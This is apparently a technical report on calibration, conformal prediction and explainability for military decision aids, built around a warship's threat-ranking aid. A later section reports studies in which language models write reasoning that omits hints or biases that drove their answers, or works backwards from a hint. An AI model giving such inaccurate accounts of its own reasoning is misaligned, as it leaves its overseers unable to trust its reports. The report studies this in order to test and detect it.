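Suppose the aid consists of five networks. Track 40 is a propeller aircraft circling slowly 30 miles away. The recordings contain many similar aircraft, half of them enemy patrol planes and half fishery patrols, so all five networks output 0.5. Track 41 is a large drone of a type absent from the recordings, and the five networks output 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0.5. Both tracks average 0.5, so a display that shows only the average shows the same value for both.

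The difference appears in the entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a probability $p$ in bits:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and 0 at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. The networks' disagreement is the entropy of their average output minus the average of their separate entropies:

$$\text{track 40: } 1 - \frac{1+1+1+1+1}{5} = 0 \qquad \text{track 41: } 1 - \frac{0+0+0+0+1}{5} = 0.8$$

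Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty, seen in track 40, aleatoric and the second, seen in track 41, epistemic. More recordings of circling aircraft would not help with track 40, but a radio call might. The officer should ignore the 0.5 for track 41, and the system's developers need recordings of drones.

How much uncertainty the crew can resolve depends partly on the system's design. A camera that could read the markings on track 40 would let the crew resolve the ambiguity about that track. Other uncertainty will remain with any sensor. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares predicting an enemy's next move to predicting an opponent's in rock, paper, scissors.

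This measure of disagreement can also be too low. Outputs of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 differ enough to change a captain's mind, but they score only 0.06 bits. Some researchers prefer to compare the networks in pairs. One pairwise measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is infinite for track 41 because some networks assign a probability of 0 to an outcome to which others assign 1. A bounded alternative, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, gives 0.42.

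None of these measures can detect a mistake that all five networks share. If all five have learned to rely on an easterly bearing, they will make the same mistake about a harmless aircraft from the east, and the measured disagreement will be close to zero.

### Checking calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check it, testers group tracks that the aid gave about the same probability of being hostile and count how many proved hostile. If the aid gave 200 tracks a 90% probability, about 180 should be hostile. Chance alone would usually put the count between 172 and 188, so a count of 150 would show that the aid is overconfident.

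A common summary is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the outputs into bins by probability, measure the gap in each bin and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of tracks in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{observed rate}_b - \text{average stated probability}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose 60 of the 600 tracks that the aid marks as 10% likely to be hostile are hostile, as are 90 of the 200 it marks at 50% and 150 of the 200 it marks at 90%. The gaps are 0, 5 and 15 percentage points, and the error, averaged over all tracks, is 4 points. Although that average is small, the aid is 15 points too confident about the aircraft the captain is most likely to fire at, so testers should report the gap for each bin as well as the average.

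An aid can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If 200 of 10,000 aircraft are hostile, an aid that gives every aircraft a 2% probability of being hostile has no calibration error, but it cannot rank them. The Brier score also reflects how well an aid separates hostile aircraft from the rest. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for hostile, 0 for not), so lower is better. The first aid scores 0.020. An aid that gives 90% to 200 aircraft, of which 180 are hostile, and 0.2% to the rest scores 0.004.

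At the same 2% rate of hostile aircraft, a ship checking calibration at sea would have to track about 9,000 aircraft to meet 180 hostile ones. Most of the evidence will therefore come from simulators or exercises, and it shows calibration only under those conditions.

Temperature scaling is the simplest fix for an overconfident network. Engineers divide the network's raw scores by a single number, which they choose using labelled examples held out of training. For a yes-or-no output, dividing the log-odds by 2 lowers a probability of 94% to 80%. The ranking of tracks by probability doesn't change.

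Rescaling a model's probabilities can do harm if they were already well calibrated. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) tried it on a well-calibrated drone detector, and the calibration error rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.058. The software's fixed thresholds then let through a different set of detections, and its tracking score on colour video fell from 64.3 to 62.2. Engineers who rescale the warship's probabilities would therefore have to reset the threshold for every alert that depends on them.

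### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any trained classifier, including an opaque one. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) applied the method to frames from drone videos of events such as floods, fires and traffic collisions.

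Suppose the ship's camera software sorts aircraft into four types, and the navy wants the right type in the set 90% of the time. Engineers take 99 labelled pictures that they did not use in training. For each one, they subtract the probability that the software gave the correct type from 1, so a high score means the software did badly. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with $n$ pictures and an accepted error rate of $\alpha$, they take the score in position

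$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the threshold is 0.8, the set for a new aircraft includes every type with a probability of at least 0.2. For track 27, the software might give 0.55 to fighter, 0.30 to patrol aircraft, 0.10 to helicopter and 0.05 to airliner. The display would then show "fighter or patrol aircraft". A longer list means more uncertainty.

The guarantee is an average over all aircraft. Suppose 100 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile. If the sets contain the right type for 880 of the 900 harmless aircraft but only 20 of the hostile ones, they still reach 90% overall. Engineers can calibrate each group separately, but hostile examples are scarce. With ten recorded attacks, a 90% guarantee for hostile aircraft requires setting the threshold at the worst of the ten scores. A 95% guarantee requires every set to list all four types, because the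 formula puts the threshold at the eleventh score and there are only ten.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that new cases come from the same source as the calibration examples, so their order doesn't matter. An enemy who deliberately changes tactics breaks this assumption. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* warns that deceptive behaviour can quickly make training data obsolete.

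A new theatre can break the assumption without any deception. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that prediction sets contain the right answer less often than intended when a harder group of cases becomes more common. For example, if the sets contain the right type for 95% of pictures from northern waters and 75% from southern waters, a calibration set with three northern pictures for every southern one gives 90% coverage. On a ship that sails south, coverage drops to 75%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that a change in the mix of diagnoses was enough to void the guarantee. It recommends collecting new calibration data for each setting, but a ship arriving in a new theatre may have no labelled pictures from it.

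Conformal prediction's coverage can fall far below its target when the data distribution shifts. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined several prediction tasks on data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a 90% coverage target. Coverage ranged from 84% to nearly 100% in validation, but from 12% to 100% after the shift. Software for detecting changes in the data flagged every task, so it could not show which ones had failed. An adaptive version of the method restored average coverage under severe shift but made the prediction sets much less informative.

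### Measurements on aerial and military images

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test on overhead images. It covered 16 image models, 15 of them pretrained, with the same kind of small classifier trained on top of each. The models were then tested on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. On clear images they were right 84% of the time on average, with calibration errors of about 4 percentage points. Accuracy fell to 34% in the middle of five grades of cloud and 15% in the heaviest. That fall is unsurprising, since no one could classify ground hidden by complete cloud, but confidence did not fall with it. Calibration errors in the heaviest cloud ranged from 32 to 82 percentage points, and nearly all the models were overconfident.

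The usual fixes for poor calibration did not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, fitted on clear images, left the satellite-trained models with an average calibration error of 40 points in moderate cloud. Ensembles helped only partly, but their five members shared one image model and differed only in the classifier on top, so the result is weaker evidence about ensembles of separate networks. A Bayesian classifier (a Gaussian process) roughly halved the error in severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Referring the least confident tenth of cases to a person brought almost no improvement in the worst conditions. A buyer could not choose a safe model from tests on clear images either, because the models' calibration ranking on those images had almost no relation to their ranking in cloud.

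Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for signs of unfamiliar input inside the network instead of relying on its confidence. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this approach at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, using radar images of military vehicles. The researchers trained classifiers on simulated images with heavy noise added. For each new image, they measured the distance between the 256 numbers in the network's last hidden layer and those of the nearest reference example. They flagged the image as unfamiliar if that distance exceeded nearly all the distances among the reference examples.

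The method flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of random noise. It did much worse at predicting mistakes. Across four versions of the classifier:

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a much higher angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

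On the high-angle images, the version that flagged the most was also the most accurate. The flags were somewhat informative for the real images from similar angles, where the versions classified 52–78% of flagged images correctly and 76–92% of the others. But an analyst who discarded every flagged image would have lost many correct classifications. Wider use may not come soon, since *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, lists uncertainty estimates and the detection of unfamiliar input as future work.

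### How well language models know their limits

A language model can word the same answer in many ways. The probability of a particular sentence is a poor measure of confidence, because it falls as the sentence gets longer and depends on wording as well as meaning. Semantic entropy avoids part of this problem. Software asks the model the same question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers place an enemy unit north of a river and three place it south, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten give the same wrong location, the entropy is zero, so the method does not detect errors that the model makes consistently.

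A staff officer can also ask the model for a confidence estimate. Gillis and Trappenberg describe these estimates as easy to obtain but fragile. The estimates' calibration varies widely with how the user asks, and gets worse with unfamiliar material or prompts designed to mislead. A reply of "90% sure" therefore needs the same check as any other probability, on the kind of question the officer will ask.

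Another test of self-knowledge is whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It reports accuracy separately from the hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. Accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the firm's overall index and avoiding hallucination for 5%, so a model can rank highly while guessing often. The firm revised the test in October, so older scores are not directly comparable with newer ones. Before the revision, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, and versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable had the three highest accuracy scores, between 65% and 67% (Artificial Analysis, *All evaluations*). On the revised test in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second for accuracy,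 behind Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

Guessing instead of declining to answer can greatly increase the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the first guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 400, then 240 of its 840 answers are wrong, or 29%. If the second does so on 5%, then 20 of its 620 answers are wrong, or about 3%. A low guessing rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, though, because a model that declined every question would score zero. The test also covers general facts, while an assistant in Maven can search documents, so a military buyer would need to measure the rate on its own material.

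### Showing a probability to an operator

Even a well-calibrated probability can mislead readers who misunderstand what it refers to. In a 2005 study, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. New York was the only city where a majority knew it meant rain on three in ten days like that one. Others thought it meant rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area.

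Words for probability can also be misread. In 1964, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent described how colleagues had agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When he asked what odds each had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent's example did not involve a crew at a console, but it supports putting a fixed range beside each word on the display, so that "High" always means, for example, above 70%.

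The number should also come with the group of cases it is based on. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. They recommend the second because it describes what happened before and leaves the forecast to the commander. Their recommendation is not based on a trial. On the warship, the line for a track might read "180 of 200 similar tracks in trials were hostile", followed by where the trials took place, which would give an officer in different waters a reason to doubt the figure.

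A reference group would also improve the Red Cross's example of a display that reads "85% confidence prediction that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank". The figure does not show whether the other 15% is mostly friendly tanks or mostly buses, and a commander would need to know that before ordering a strike. The display could list the most likely alternatives, as a conformal set does.

The screen should not show "50%" for track 41, the drone that appears in none of the recordings. It could instead show "no similar aircraft in training data" and leave the crew to rely on the radio and other sensors. But if this warning behaved like the flags in the radar experiment, it would appear on many aircraft that the aid had classified correctly, and officers would soon learn to ignore it. Before adding the warning to the screen, the navy should measure how often it would appear on correct outputs.

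## Explaining neural networks and language models after the fact

If the warship's aid uses a neural network, the reasons on its display have to be after-the-fact explanations. Some methods of producing them require access to the network's weights, while others only require running it many times. Engineers have developed ways to test whether the explanations are faithful to the network's computation.

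### Heat maps over images

A heat map is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of a picture that counted most towards the network's answer. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, takes one picture and one possible label, such as "fighter". Inside an image network, a late layer turns the picture into a stack of small grids, each with high values where the network has detected a particular pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for "fighter" would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly. It uses the average as that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids and drops any negative values:

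$$\text{map} = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Bigr)$$

Here $A_k$ is the $k$th grid and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. The software stretches the result over the picture, and an analyst might see the aircraft's wings in red.

The map shows which parts of the image influenced the network's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the wings are red on the map, the network could have been responding to their shape, their paint or a missile underneath. The grids are also coarse. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for CNNs on SAR images* (2025), a paper on target recognition in radar images, notes that Grad-CAM's maps can miss parts of the target and lose fine detail.

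An ordinary heat map may also fail to show why the software chose one label over another. A map that highlights a vehicle's tracks, for example, doesn't explain why the software chose "tank" over "bulldozer", since both have tracks. For maps that compare two labels, *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes a test that removes the highlighted regions and checks whether they distinguished one label from the other.

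Another approach tests whether a model relies on a particular kind of object. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) describe software that finds pictures containing an object such as a road, covers the object and measures how much the model's output changes. They applied it to a leading model for outlining crop fields in satellite images and found that the model relied on arable land, as it should, but also on urban areas. The method needs no access to the model's weights, but it can only test objects that someone has thought of.

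### Dividing a score among its inputs

For data such as speed and height, the usual explanation is a list showing how much each input contributed to the model's output. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a standard way to calculate these contributions.

Suppose an aid gives an aircraft a threat score of 10 if it shows neither of two cues, 40 if it only fails to reply to the identification signal, 30 if it is only descending towards the ship, and 80 if it does both. The cues together add 70 points, but how much each adds depends on which comes first:

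| Order | Missing reply adds | Descent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reply first | 30 | 40 |
| Descent first | 50 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 30 |

The display would credit 40 points to the missing reply and 30 to the descent. For $n$ inputs, the method averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

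Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs that leaves out input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in $S$ are present.

The contributions always add up to the total, but they don't show that the two cues reinforce each other. Separately, the missing reply adds 30 points and the descent adds 20. Another 20 points appear only when both cues are present, and the method splits these equally between them. A second aid might score 10 with neither cue, 50 with the missing reply alone, 40 with the descent alone and 80 with both. Its display would show the same contributions of 40 and 30, although its cues do not reinforce each other. If the aircraft then replied, the first aid's score would fall from 80 to 30, and the second's would fall only to 40. An officer who subtracted the displayed 40 points would therefore predict the second aid's new score correctly but not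 the first's. The makers could avoid this by listing the joint effect separately, so that the first aid's display shows 30 for the missing reply, 20 for the descent and 20 for the two together.

Computing exact Shapley values requires a score for every combination of inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

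A network also can't run with an input missing, so engineers have to substitute another value, as in the faithfulness test for the warship's display. The value they choose can change the calculated contributions. Some substitutions describe an aircraft that couldn't exist, and nobody knows whether the network's output means anything in those cases.

### Stand-in models

Engineers can also train a simple, readable model to copy the network's outputs, and then study that model instead. LIME, a popular method, does this for one case at a time. It makes many slightly altered versions of the input, runs them through the network and fits a weighted sum to the results. Researchers once used it to show that a network was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. The weights are valid only for inputs close to the original case, so a sum fitted around an aircraft at 3,000 feet may be wrong for an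 aircraft at 20,000.

A stand-in model can also copy a system's behaviour across a whole mission. *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, by Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, describes one for uncrewed boats. Ten simulated missions produced 5,056 records, each with five facts about a boat's state, such as its current objective, and which of six behaviours it was carrying out. A small decision tree trained on these records predicted the behaviour correctly about 90% of the time. In a trial with two real boats on the Charles River in Boston, it was right 99% of the time, though the trial left out one of the behaviours the tree had confused in simulation. The software turned each prediction into a sentence for the operator.

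One of the four explanations that the researchers show in detail was false because it did not reflect that the boat had already started its survey. A stand-in model such as this tree can only identify causes that are among its inputs, and the researchers suspect that some of its errors arose because the boat's software used an internal state missing from their records.

High agreement between a network and its copy does not prove that they rely on the same information. If low aircraft in the recordings are nearly always slow, a network that relies on height and a copy that relies on speed will agree on almost every track. They will disagree about a low, fast aircraft, the case the captain most needs to understand.

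### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "above 9,000 feet, track 27 would have been below 50%". The software starts from the real readings $x$ and searches for the nearest set of readings $x'$ that crosses the line:

$$\text{minimise } d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to } f(x') < 0.5$$

Here $f$ is the network's output and $d$ measures the size of the change. An engineer can check a counterfactual by running the network on the new readings, so it is easier to verify than a heat map.

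There are usually many possible counterfactuals, and the one the system displays depends on how its developers defined distance, such as whether they count 1,000 feet of altitude as a bigger change than 20 knots of speed. If the nearest change is a three-degree shift in bearing, the crew can't do much with it, but a tester should investigate at once. A counterfactual also describes only the model, so an attacker that climbs to 9,000 feet is still attacking even if the model no longer labels it hostile. An enemy who obtained a list of these explanations would know how to look harmless.

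### Retrieved training examples

An investigator may want to know which recordings led the network to make a particular mistake. The direct method is to remove one recording, retrain the network and see whether the mistake goes away. If the small threat-ranking network took a minute to train, repeating this for 10,000 recordings would take about a week. Random differences between training runs could still hide the effect of a single recording. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that this approach is infeasible for large language models.

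Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining:

$$I = -\nabla L(\text{test})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\text{train})$$

$L$ is the network's error on an example, and each $\nabla L$ describes how that error responds to small changes in the weights. $H$ describes how the average training error curves as the weights change. A negative result means that counting the training example more heavily in training would reduce the error on the test case. For the small network with 3,151 weights, $H$ has about ten million entries, which a laptop can handle. For a model with a billion weights, it would have a billion billion entries, so engineers must approximate it.

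Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, show that retrieved training examples can reveal a problem that a heat map of the input conceals. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows after putting a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network learned to look for the square and often misclassified sheep as cows when it was missing. In a misclassified picture, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which looked sensible but concealed the problem. It could not highlight the square because the picture had none. A simpler method related to influence functions retrieved training pictures of sheep with red squares, and a second heat map, drawn on those pictures, marked the square.

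Results for language models are less encouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that keyword search finds the relevant training text better than influence-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an alternative that needs more computation, in which researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and calculate how including each example changes the output. This is realistic for the warship's small network.

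### Internal features

Interpretability researchers look for patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts people recognise. In a method called TCAV, an engineer collects pictures with and without a feature, such as swept wings, and finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separates the two groups. The software then measures how much the output responds to a small move in that direction and shows the user a score for each feature.

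Tokas and colleagues compared TCAV's scores with how much the network's output changed when they covered the feature in the picture. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.03 and 0.32 across three networks and two sets of pictures. Their own method did better, but it also works by covering features, so the comparison favoured it. TCAV's low scores are still a reason not to give an analyst a list of TCAV scores without testing it first.

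Newer methods trace how features in a language model combine to produce an answer, and show the result as a diagram. The diagram can reveal steps that the model's own explanation leaves out, but it is for engineers and investigators with access to the weights. It may also omit anything the researchers could not identify.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The example requirement for the warship's display included one test, in which testers replace the input that the display lists first and check whether the output changes more than when they replace any other input. With images, the result depends heavily on how testers remove part of the picture.

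Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven heat-map methods on a network that classified breast scans. They removed patches of the scans in each map's order of importance and tracked the network's confidence. A faithful map should make confidence fall quickly, which gives a low score. When they removed the patches from the network's calculation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512. When they painted the patches black instead, the scores were 0.347 and 0.355, so Grad-CAM looked hardly better than chance. Black patches probably disrupt the network wherever they are, because they resemble nothing in the training data. The network was right only 57% of the time, and the methods may rank differently on a more accurate one. A buyer should still ask how a supplier removed the inputs before accepting its faithfulness score.

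*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a second test, in which engineers replace the network's weights with random numbers. An explanation that stays the same afterward cannot be describing what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation, a once popular heat-map method, failed because its maps looked much the same after the whole network was randomized. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as essentially an edge detector. Integrated Gradients passed in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), where the correlation between its maps before and after randomization fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

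*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the images used, and that Guided Backpropagation passed on images designed to have a known right answer. Passing also proves little, because a program that drew random blobs would pass too. But the test takes little effort to run, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to software that draws boxes around objects, as Maven's does.

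In the most demanding test, engineers train a copy of the network on data with a deliberate flaw, confirm that the copy relies on the flaw, and check whether the explanation reveals it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They then scored how closely each heat map resembled a map that marked only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1 and two unrelated photographs score close to 0.

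For the network that relied on the tag, four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. For a normal network that ignored the tag, the same methods still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on tagged X-rays. A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network used it. None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background, and the maps showed little sign of a problem when the images shown did not contain the planted cue. In a related study of 200 people, participants who did not know about the cue did not conclusively reject the flawed networks, whichever method they used. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some methods may detect unknown cues.

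For the warship, testers could add a small mark to every training picture of a hostile aircraft, train a copy of the model on the altered set, and check whether the heat map highlights the mark. They should also try a change that nobody can see at a glance, such as a slight shift in brightness.

### Why a language model's reasons may not be its own

A language model can write an explanation of its answer, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, can help the model solve a problem because it can use each step in the next. But the text does not record the calculations that produce it. Training encourages plausible text and correct answers, and a model can produce both without describing those calculations accurately.

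A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined features for adding the numbers with others that worked like a lookup table, for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

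In another experiment, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended at 4, but its internal features showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. A staff officer who asks an assistant to assess a plan the commander already favours could similarly get an assessment worked backwards from the commander's preference.

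*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a way to test a model's written reasoning by cutting it short. If the model gives the same answer after half the steps, the remaining steps probably did not produce it. Few people who rely on such reasoning seem to run checks like this. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on the subject, and 21.7% built a method or safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning was faithful. Among papers on autonomous systems, 14 of 37 did.

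### How often influential cues go unmentioned

In most experiments on whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint towards a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

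In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models were not clearly better. The rate was 53.9% when the hint was a professor's opinion and 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer before. On a military staff, the nearest equivalents are a senior officer's view and an earlier assessment, both of which will often be in the prompt.

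These percentages depend on how researchers measure them. Classifying the same cases a second way gave an overall rate of 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A navy would have to measure the rate for its own assistant, especially since newer models have replaced many of those tested.

The usefulness of an explanation also depends on which text the officer can see. Many models produce a long working text and then a short answer, and some products show only the answer. Young searched the working texts and the answers for words connected with the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of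 them the hint appeared in the working text but not in the answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. A product that shows only the answer may therefore omit the most useful part of the explanation.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave something out and still be faithful in what it includes. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the answers influenced by a hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. Yet in many settings, replacing that reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to them. Over 16 attempts at the same question with a professor's hint, the chance that at least one attempt mentioned the hint rose to almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts hardly raised this chance when the hint was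 in hidden labels or visual marks.

Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning altogether, and testers could use repeated attempts to look for missing causes. It is less reassuring for an officer, who usually reads one explanation and will be misled if it omits the decisive cue, whatever researchers call the omission.

Models can also fail to mention a cue that influenced them when nobody has planted a hint. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions. They changed one detail at a time and compared the decisions. In 2,500 loan applications, a sentence suggesting that the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Where the decision flipped, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In the other cases,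 it might call the same debts a serious concern in one version of the application and acceptable in the other.

The same test would work on a military assistant and needs no access to its weights. Testers could take several hundred intelligence reports, change only the name of a village or the nationality of the source, and count how often the assessment changes. They should also test any model that ranks the output of other models, as a model might in a system of agents. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), language models that graded written answers mentioned planted details about the author, such as age, in an average of 10% of cases on one set of texts and 2% on another.

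### Citing a document and explaining a judgement

An assistant like those in Maven can cite the documents behind its answer. An officer can then check whether a document supports a claim, which is often more useful than reading the model's account of its own reasoning. *DeepFaith* (2026) applies this idea to cyber defence, where language models write incident reports from recorded evidence.

Citations do not show why a model reached its judgement. Suppose an assistant recommends moving a supply convoy to the northern road and cites three reports that the southern road is mined. Even if all three are real and accurate, the officer cannot tell whether the assistant ignored a fourth report that the northern road is flooded, or why it gave these sources more weight than others. A tester can delete the three reports and run the request again. If the recommendation stays the same, the assistant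 did not need those reports to reach it, even though they support it.

Models can also judge sources badly. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models responded to whether a source sounded methodical, and gave about as much credence to sources with specious numbers as to those with plausible ones. Turning on written reasoning did not correct this in any of the four models that allowed it.

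Even a summary of a single document may misrepresent it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), about 65% of Claude's reasoning texts on one group of sources contained an argument that the source was misinformation before the model misrepresented it. An analyst who needs an accurate summary of enemy propaganda should therefore compare the summary with the original.

### Automated cyber defence

Some of the most detailed defence work on these methods concerns software that protects military networks. Such software often learns by reinforcement, trying actions in a simulator and receiving points for good results. An analyst then has to understand a whole series of actions.

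*Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) describes a British research programme led by the defence ministry's science laboratory. One team built a dashboard that shows the defending software's actions on a diagram of the network. It has separate views for following events step by step and for reviewing them afterwards, because the team found that these tasks need different designs. The team explained why the software acted using replays, Shapley values and a method that splits the expected reward into its parts. For example, isolating a server might be worth 6 points for containing an intruder and minus 2 for interrupting a service, and the analyst would see both figures and the total of 4.

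User evaluations showed that analysts also needed context and suggestions for remedies. The team warned against confusing a good explanation with a good decision, since an analyst may give a high rating to a clear explanation of a poor action.

Other projects in the programme had mixed results. One combined a neural network with readable logic and gave analysts a clear interface for questioning the model, but the model was poor at identifying malicious insiders. Another extracted the activity of individual units in a network and linked some of it to the state of the simulated system. It also found that the later units discard information, so their activity gives an incomplete picture of the software's input. A third studied how attackers can use explanations to reconstruct the training data. Its best defence, which included adding noise, increased the error in the reconstructed data by about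 33% on average. A navy that shares explanations with allies faces the same risk, and would have to check that any added noise did not make the explanations less faithful.

Researchers have since tried to use explanations in the decision itself. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals explain single predictions but have no effect on what the software does next. Its design uses an explanation score in training and in deciding whether to allow an action. *DeepXplain* (2026) similarly tries to align what the software learns with evidence that people can interpret. These approaches could stop some actions that nobody can justify, but training software to score well on explanations may also teach it to produce convincing but unfaithful ones. Testers would therefore need faithfulness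 tests that were not used in training.

### Matching methods to questions

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey by Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), lists "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to" among the questions users ask. The table applies such questions to the warship and to a headquarters that uses a language model.

| Question | Who asks it | Method | Check before relying on it |
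|---|---|---|---|
| Why is this aircraft ranked so high? | Air warfare officer | Shapley values, with joint effects on a separate line | Replace the top input and rerun the network |
| What in the picture led to this label? | Image analyst | Heat map, or covering a named object | Scramble the weights, then plant a known cue |
| Why this label and not that one? | Image analyst | Heat map that compares the two labels | Cover the marked area and see whether the other label overtakes |
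| What would change the answer? | Captain or tester | Counterfactual | Rerun with the new readings and ask whether a real aircraft could produce them |
| How does the system usually behave? | Tester | Stand-in model | Compare it with the network on new cases, separately for each aircraft type |
| Where did the network learn this? | Investigator | Retrieved training examples | Retrain without those examples |
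| What is the network detecting internally? | Engineer | Internal features | Change the feature and see whether the output moves |
| What supports this statement? | Staff officer | Cited documents | Open them and look for contrary reports |
| What influenced this recommendation? | Staff officer or tester | Written reasoning, as a source of leads | Change one detail at a time and rerun many times |

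## Trials of whether explanations improve operators' decisions

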